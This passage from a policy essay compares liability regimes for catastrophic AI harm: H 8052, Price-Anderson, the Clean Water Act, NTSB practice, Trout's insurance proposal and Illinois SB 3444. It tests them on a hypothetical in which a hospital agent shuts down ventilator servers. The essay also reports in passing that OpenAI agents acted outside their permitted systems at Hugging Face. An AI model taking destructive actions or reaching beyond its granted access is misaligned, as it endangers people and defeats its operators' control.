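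H 8052 specifies how to attribute a state of mind to a machine, which California's SB 53 does not. A court would presume that an AI system had the relevant mental state if a human who took similar actions in similar circumstances would have had it, and the developer could try to rebut the presumption. Suppose the hospital agent shut down servers that its own inventory listed as running ventilators. A human technician who did that would be negligent, so the developer could be liable in all four versions. If the inventory wrongly listed the servers as unused, a careful human might have made the same mistake, and the developer would owe nothing under the bill.

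The families could also lose because the user was careless. The bill applies only if the user neither intended the harmful conduct nor caused it through negligence. In an earlier version of the hospital case, the technician approved the agent's plan without checking it. If a court found that this was negligent and helped cause the shutdown, the developer would not be strictly liable, even though its agent had acted just as carelessly.

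Rhode Island legislators have tried versions of this before. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* quotes Senator Victoria Gu as saying that the 2025 legislation "narrowly focuses on accidental harms", and BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025) records that the Senate version died that June. A change in H 8052 could work against victims. Under the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), a developer could defeat strict liability by proving that its system had met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. Under H 8052, the same proof is an "absolute defense" to any liability, including under the common law and existing statutes.

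Suppose the developer in version B had received explicit warnings that its agent relied on outdated inventories, and released it anyway. The inventory lists the ventilator servers as unused, so the agent shuts them down, as a careful technician might have done. Today the families could sue the developer for negligence and use the warnings as evidence. Under H 8052, the developer could defeat that claim by showing that the agent had behaved as well as a careful technician.

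## Using effects to open a case and fault to grade it

Most of these liability proposals choose one standard of fault for the whole case. Older rules for nuclear power, oil spills and aviation work in two stages. An accident's effects determine whether the rules apply, and a separate step determines what difference fault makes. Fault no longer matters in the worst nuclear accidents, raises the fine after an oil spill, and can change who leads the investigation after a plane crash. Illinois's 2026 bill SB 3444 also combined effects with fault, but it would have made a careless developer harder to sue once the harm was large enough.

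### Nuclear accidents: large effects remove defences

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because companies were unwilling to build reactors while a single accident could bankrupt them. The Act caps the industry's liability for an accident and makes sure money is available up to the cap. Each operator buys insurance, and if that runs out, the operators of all the large reactors have to contribute. The insurance and contributions now total about $16 billion.

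In 1966 Congress added a special rule for the worst accidents, which it called "extraordinary nuclear occurrences". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether an accident qualifies, and no court can review its decision. It has to find two things:

- *A substantial release.* Radioactive material or radiation has reached places outside the site. One measure is a whole-body dose of 20 rem to someone there.
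- *Substantial damage.* It is enough that five people outside the site die or go into hospital with radiation injuries within 30 days, or that the damage outside the site comes to $5 million.

If the NRC makes both findings, the companies and their insurers lose most of their defences. They can't argue that they took reasonable care or that the victim was careless. They also can't use a shorter filing deadline to block someone who sues within three years of discovering the injury. Victims still have to prove that the radiation harmed them. After a smaller accident, people can still sue, but the companies keep whatever defences state law allows.

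The NRC has never declared an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. In April 1980 it decided that even Three Mile Island didn't qualify. About half the core of a reactor there had melted in March 1979, in the worst accident at an American commercial nuclear plant, but the containment building held nearly all the radioactive material. The highest dose anyone could have received at the edge of the site was below 0.1 rem, compared with the 20 rem in the rule. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, so the damage might well have been large enough, but the rule also requires a substantial release.

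Insurers had already begun paying the living expenses of families who evacuated, so the decision didn't leave people without compensation. A declaration also wouldn't have helped much with the roughly 2,000 injury claims that followed. In 1996 a federal judge rejected the test cases for lack of evidence that radiation had caused the illnesses, and defendants can still dispute causation under the special rule.

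A legislature that copied this rule for AI would need an equivalent of the release. The obvious candidate is a model acting outside the systems its operator gave it access to, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. But the hospital agent did enormous damage without escaping, because the hospital company had given it access to the whole network. Unlike radioactive material, an AI agent can hurt the public without getting out, so a test of damage alone would suit AI better.

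### Oil spills: fault multiplies the penalty

Under the Clean Water Act, when oil spills into American waters, the owner or operator of the source faces a civil penalty for each barrel, even if it took every precaution. In 2010, the maximum was $1,100 a barrel, or $4,300 if the spill resulted from gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

In April 2010 an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. The government and BP, which was in charge of the well, disagreed about both stages of the calculation, the amount of oil spilled and BP's degree of fault. The government estimated that 4.19 million barrels had reached the Gulf, and BP estimated 2.45 million. In January 2015 Judge Carl Barbier put the figure at 3.19 million. He had already found, in September 2014, that BP was guilty of gross negligence and wilful misconduct.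 Among other things, its staff had misread a pressure test that should have shown them the well wasn't sealed.

| Finding about BP | Maximum per barrel | Maximum for 3.19 million barrels |
|---|---|---|
| No fault, or ordinary negligence | $1,100 | About $3.5 billion |
| Gross negligence or wilful misconduct | $4,300 | About $13.7 billion |

The finding of gross negligence could therefore have added up to $10.2 billion to BP's penalty. BP appealed, then settled before Judge Barbier had set a penalty. It agreed to pay the federal government and five Gulf states about $20.8 billion, including $5.5 billion under the Clean Water Act. The Clean Water Act payment works out at about $1,724 a barrel, which is more than BP could have owed without gross negligence but only 40% of the higher maximum.

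The first stage covered even Anadarko Petroleum, which owned a quarter of the well but had no part in running it. Judge Barbier found that the company wasn't at fault and still ordered it to pay $159.5 million, or $50 a barrel. He could set such a low rate because the $1,100 was a maximum and the Act requires judges to consider culpability, the seriousness of the spill and the company's efforts to limit the damage, among other factors.

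Under this design, the penalty rises gradually with the size of the spill, so a company pays slightly more for 100 barrels than for 99. A grossly negligent company faces a higher maximum penalty at every size. The design also separates arguments about the spill's size from arguments about fault, so experts on oil flow didn't have to settle what BP's staff were thinking.

AI harm has no single unit like the barrel, but a legislature could use several. For example, it could set a maximum penalty of $1 million per death plus 5% of property damage, and quadruple both amounts for gross negligence, recklessness or intent. In the hospital case, the ordinary maximum would be $130 million, with $60 million for the deaths and $70 million for the property. For the developer who ignored explicit warnings (version B), the maximum would be $520 million.

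The size of the penalty still depends partly on luck. A reckless developer whose agent hurts nobody would pay nothing under this formula, so a regulator would need separate penalties for dangerous conduct that happens to cause no harm.

### Aviation: separate investigations of cause and crime

Aviation law separates the two questions by giving them to different people. Under international rules, accident investigators work only to prevent further accidents and must not apportion blame or liability. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) works the same way. It invites technical experts from the airline and the manufacturer to take part, because they know the aircraft best, but excludes their lawyers and insurers.

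The NTSB must give the FBI priority if the Attorney General, in consultation with the NTSB's chair, determines that the circumstances "reasonably indicate" that the crash may have been an intentional criminal act. The NTSB can still continue its own investigation.

Congress wrote that rule in 2000, after the difficult investigation of TWA Flight 800, which exploded off Long Island in 1996, killing all 230 people on board. The FBI suspected a bomb or a missile and ran a criminal investigation alongside the NTSB's, and there was considerable friction between the two agencies. The FBI closed its investigation after 16 months without finding evidence of a crime. In 2000 the NTSB concluded that vapour in a fuel tank had exploded, probably because of a short circuit.

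In the first days after the hospital shutdown, investigators wouldn't know which version had happened. Under the aviation model, the deaths alone would be enough to send a safety team, and the FBI would take over the lead only if evidence suggested that the developer wanted the disaster (version A). A developer who ignored warnings might still have committed a crime, but not an intentional one, so safety investigators would keep the lead while prosecutors opened a separate case.

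That arrangement could make interviews difficult in version B. The safety team would want to talk to the managers who read the warnings, but those managers would know that prosecutors wanted the same facts. The ban on using NTSB reports in lawsuits doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a manager who expects charges may say very little. Aviation partly solves this with cockpit recorders, which provide evidence even if nobody is willing to talk. Within two days of the Germanwings crash, a French prosecutor used the recording to announce that the co-pilot appeared to have acted deliberately.

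The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is its log, together with the developer's test results. The NTSB can subpoena evidence, but the outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face break-in had no such power and depended on what OpenAI gave them. An AI version of the NTSB would need at least the power to copy records before anyone could alter them.

### Trout's case for copying nuclear insurance

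In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes applying much of the nuclear liability model to AI. He would make developers of frontier models liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers might define these by the amount of money lost, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the people and infrastructure affected.

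The developer's liability would have three features:

- It would be *strict*, though the developer could still argue that a victim had wrongfully caused the event or had failed to limit the loss.
- It would be *exclusive*, so victims couldn't sue anyone else for the same event.
- It would be *limited* by a cap, and developers would have to insure themselves for their liability.

Trout argues that victims can collect more with a cap on liability than without one, even though developers wouldn't pay for harm above it. Bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, so lawmakers would need to set the cap well above that limit and require insurance up to the cap. He also doubts that very high caps would make developers more careful. Above about $200 billion, he thinks they would mostly reduce their activity rather than take more precautions.

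Insurance would also correct a bias in favor of companies that underestimate the danger. The company that underestimates it most is likely to invest the most and move fastest, an effect economists call the winner's curse. Suppose the true chance of a $200 billion loss is 1% a year, but the most optimistic developer believes it is 0.2%. That developer would put its expected loss at $400 million a year, when the correct figure is $2 billion. An insurer that charged every developer based on the 1% chance would remove the advantage this developer gets from underestimating the risk.

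Insurers might then behave somewhat like regulators. Normally they have little reason to pay for safety research or press for stricter rules, because their competitors would benefit too. Customers who dislike their safety advice can also leave. Trout argues that these obstacles mostly disappear when the risk is so large that insurers must pool their money and customers must buy cover. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers reactors' liability to the public, sends specialised engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations with the operators.

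His most striking example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants. Members of the industry's mutual insurer must belong to it. When one company kept ignoring its warnings, the institute shared them with the company's board and the NRC, and brought about the dismissal of the company's chief executive and chief operating officer. Version B needed this kind of pressure, which the institute applied before any disaster.

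### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The nuclear system holds the company that operates the reactor liable, and the firm that designed it normally owes the public nothing. Trout would place liability on the AI developer, which is more like the reactor's designer. He argues that users can do less to prevent harm as a system becomes more autonomous and as its developer knows more about it than they do. But the hospital company could have saved all 60 patients by restricting the agent's access. Under exclusive liability, the patients' families couldn't sue the company, and it would have less reason to be careful with the next agent. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by letting the developer's insurer recover some of the money from a careless customer.

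The number of companies sharing liability also matters. The operators of more than 90 American reactors share the cost of a nuclear accident, and each pays up to about $160 million per reactor. If five frontier developers shared a $200 billion liability equally, each would owe $40 billion. The developers would probably also suffer losses together. A reactor fault usually stays in one plant, but thousands of customers can run copies of one faulty model, and rival developers use similar training methods.

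AI models are also harder to inspect than pipes. Engineers can calculate how a pipe will behave under pressure and check it for cracks, but AI developers can't yet explain much of what their own models do. Trout expects insurers to build models of how AI accidents would happen, because there are too few past disasters for statistics. Without a better understanding of the AI, those insurers would be guessing too. Their guesses may still be better than an optimistic developer's estimate, but they are a weaker basis for telling the developer what to fix.

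I'm also less sure than Trout that the nuclear precedent is a success. American plants have a good safety record, but the NRC also licenses every reactor and can close one down, so it's hard to tell how much of the safety came from the insurers. The payment system hasn't faced a real catastrophe either, since the claims from Three Mile Island were less than 1% of the $16 billion available today. Trout doesn't claim that insurance could replace regulation, and he expects the government to stand behind risks too large for any insurer.

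One part of his proposal improves on the nuclear rule by counting events that "easily could have" caused catastrophic losses, so a near miss could remove a developer's defences. But it is hard to decide what could easily have happened. Even for Three Mile Island, a presidential commission thought the containment would probably have held if the fuel had melted completely, but couldn't be certain.

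Trout's scheme doesn't grade fault. Its cap has no exception for reckless or malicious developers, so it would protect version A as well as version D, the developer who took all reasonable care. A legislature could fix that by lifting the cap for recklessness and intent while keeping the insurance, so that victims wouldn't have to prove either one to get paid.

### SB 3444: an immunity that begins at 100 casualties

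The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill numbered SB 3444, graded fault in a way that helped developers. It said a frontier developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its risk assessments when it released the model.

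"Critical harm" means the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage to property rights. A frontier model must have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through conduct without meaningful human intervention that, if a human had done it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or negligence.

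Suppose a developer negligently releases a model that gives an attacker the help he needs to make a chemical weapon. The developer has met the publication conditions, property damage is small, and a court would ordinarily order the developer to pay $5 million for each person killed or seriously injured.

| People killed or seriously injured | What the negligent developer owes |
|---|---|
| 99 | $495 million |
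| 100 | Nothing |

The bill's text makes a negligent developer liable for 99 casualties but immune for 100, because the immunity applies only to critical harms and ordinary law still governs anything smaller. Once the total reaches 100, the bill shields the developer from liability for all 100 victims, not only the hundredth.

This would reverse the usual incentives in a lawsuit. The developer would have a reason to prove that more people were hurt, while the victims' lawyers would argue that the hundredth person's broken wrist wasn't a "serious injury", a term the bill doesn't define. A family might win its case when the count stood at 99, and another patient's death might then bring the count to 100 before the developer had paid.

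In the hospital case, the $1.4 billion in property damage is a critical harm, but the 60 deaths are not. Read literally, the bill would let the victims' families sue the developer who should have noticed the risk (version C), while the hospital company could recover nothing for its property. A court might instead treat the whole disaster as one critical harm and bar both claims. But the bill defines critical harms, not critical events, and courts tend to read narrowly any law that takes away existing rights to sue.

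The requirement of criminal conduct makes the result stranger. If the agent's inventory correctly listed the servers as running ventilators, a human who knowingly shut them down could well be guilty of a crime, so the developer could claim the shield. If the inventory was wrong, the same act might not be a crime, in which case the harm would fall outside the definition and a negligent developer would remain liable. A developer in court would therefore want to show that its agent's conduct would have been criminal if a human had done it, and that nobody had been supervising the agent.

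Unlike California's SB 53, the Illinois bill doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. Adding separate accidents together would extend a developer's duties under SB 53, but it could extend the developer's immunity under the Illinois bill. If ten unsupervised failures each injured ten people, the developer could argue that the combined injuries met the bill's threshold of 100 and that it was therefore not liable for any of them.

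### How much would a developer have to do?

The conditions for the shield were easy to meet. A protocol had to summarise how the developer tests for critical harms, what thresholds it uses and how it reduces the risks, but the bill set no minimum standard for any of these, so a careless developer could fully comply with a weak protocol. The developer also had to state whether it would use outside assessors, but it didn't have to use them.

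A developer with a similar protocol could instead qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements for general-purpose models, or by giving a federal agency access to test its models. The publication conditions didn't apply to a new model if the developer didn't reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risk from one it had already evaluated. And because the developer had to follow its protocol only "prior to the release", it could ignore its monitoring plan afterwards without losing the shield, unless that amounted to recklessness.

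The main dispute would be over Version B. A developer loses the shield if it recklessly caused "the critical harms", which could mean it must have disregarded a risk of harm on that scale. If the developer had been warned of ten deaths and 100 people died, it could argue that it had been reckless only about a smaller accident. The bill also doesn't specify who has to prove recklessness.

Two law professors criticised the standard in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Anat Lior of Drexel University said fault typically doesn't matter for highly dangerous activities, and that it would be very hard to prove a developer had acted intentionally. Gabriel Weil, whose liability proposals go in the opposite direction, objected that developers would get almost complete protection from liability for extreme events in return for very little.

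There is a reasonable argument for limiting liability for disasters too large for any company to pay for, since fear of that liability might keep a useful product off the market. But the Price-Anderson Act guarantees victims a fund in exchange for the limit, while SB 3444 would have offered them only a document on a website. SB 3444's immunity would also have started at $1 billion, which is too low for that argument to justify. Trout's example of a cap is $200 billion.

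### OpenAI, Anthropic and the bill's fate

OpenAI supported SB 3444. A spokesperson said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology, Munis reports. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*, the company said it wanted a consistent safety framework across states, with penalties like those in California and New York. SB 3444 as introduced contained no such penalties.

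Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". It instead supported SB 3261, which would have required developers to have their safety and child protection plans independently audited and to report serious incidents to the state's attorney general. SB 3261 would also have imposed liability when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Both companies had a stake in the outcome because they would have been subject to whichever bill passed.

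The bill's shield would have had no effect on the harms most people were already hearing about. CBS News mentions a Florida investigation into whether ChatGPT helped a student accused of fatally shooting two people and wounding several others. Even if a court found OpenAI negligent in such a case, the shield would not apply, because the casualties would be far below 100 and a shooting involves neither a listed weapon nor a model acting alone.

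Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444 on February 4, 2026. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the Senate extended the bill's deadline three times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22 without recording a vote. BillTrack50 (2026) showed no further action by mid-July. Unless senators revive the bill, it will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027.

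By then OpenAI's position seemed to be changing. In May, Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* cited developments in Illinois as a sign that the company had noticed the politics of AI regulation shifting. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Illinois instead enacted SB 315, an audit law that both companies had endorsed.

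### The hospital case under each design

The table applies each design to the 60 deaths and $1.4 billion in damage. It assumes that lawmakers have adapted the nuclear, oil and aviation rules to AI with thresholds low enough to cover the case, and that victims can prove the agent caused the harm. The oil-spill row uses the invented rates from earlier. For SB 3444, the table follows the literal reading and assumes that the developer met the publication conditions, nobody supervised the agent, and a human who did the same would have committed a crime.

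| Design | A: wanted the disaster | B: ignored explicit warnings | C: should have noticed | D: took all reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson's removal of defences | Pays compensation | Pays compensation | Pays compensation | Pays compensation |
| Trout's proposal | Insurance pays, up to the cap | Insurance pays, up to the cap | Insurance pays, up to the cap | Insurance pays, up to the cap |
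| Oil-spill penalty | Up to $520 million | Up to $520 million | Up to $130 million, or $520 million if the negligence was gross | Up to $130 million, but probably much less |
| Aviation investigation | FBI can take the lead | Safety investigators lead, and prosecutors can open their own case | Safety investigators lead | Safety investigators lead |
| SB 3444 | Liable for the deaths and the property | Liable for both, if it was reckless about harm on this scale | Liable for the deaths, immune for the property | Owes nothing in negligence |
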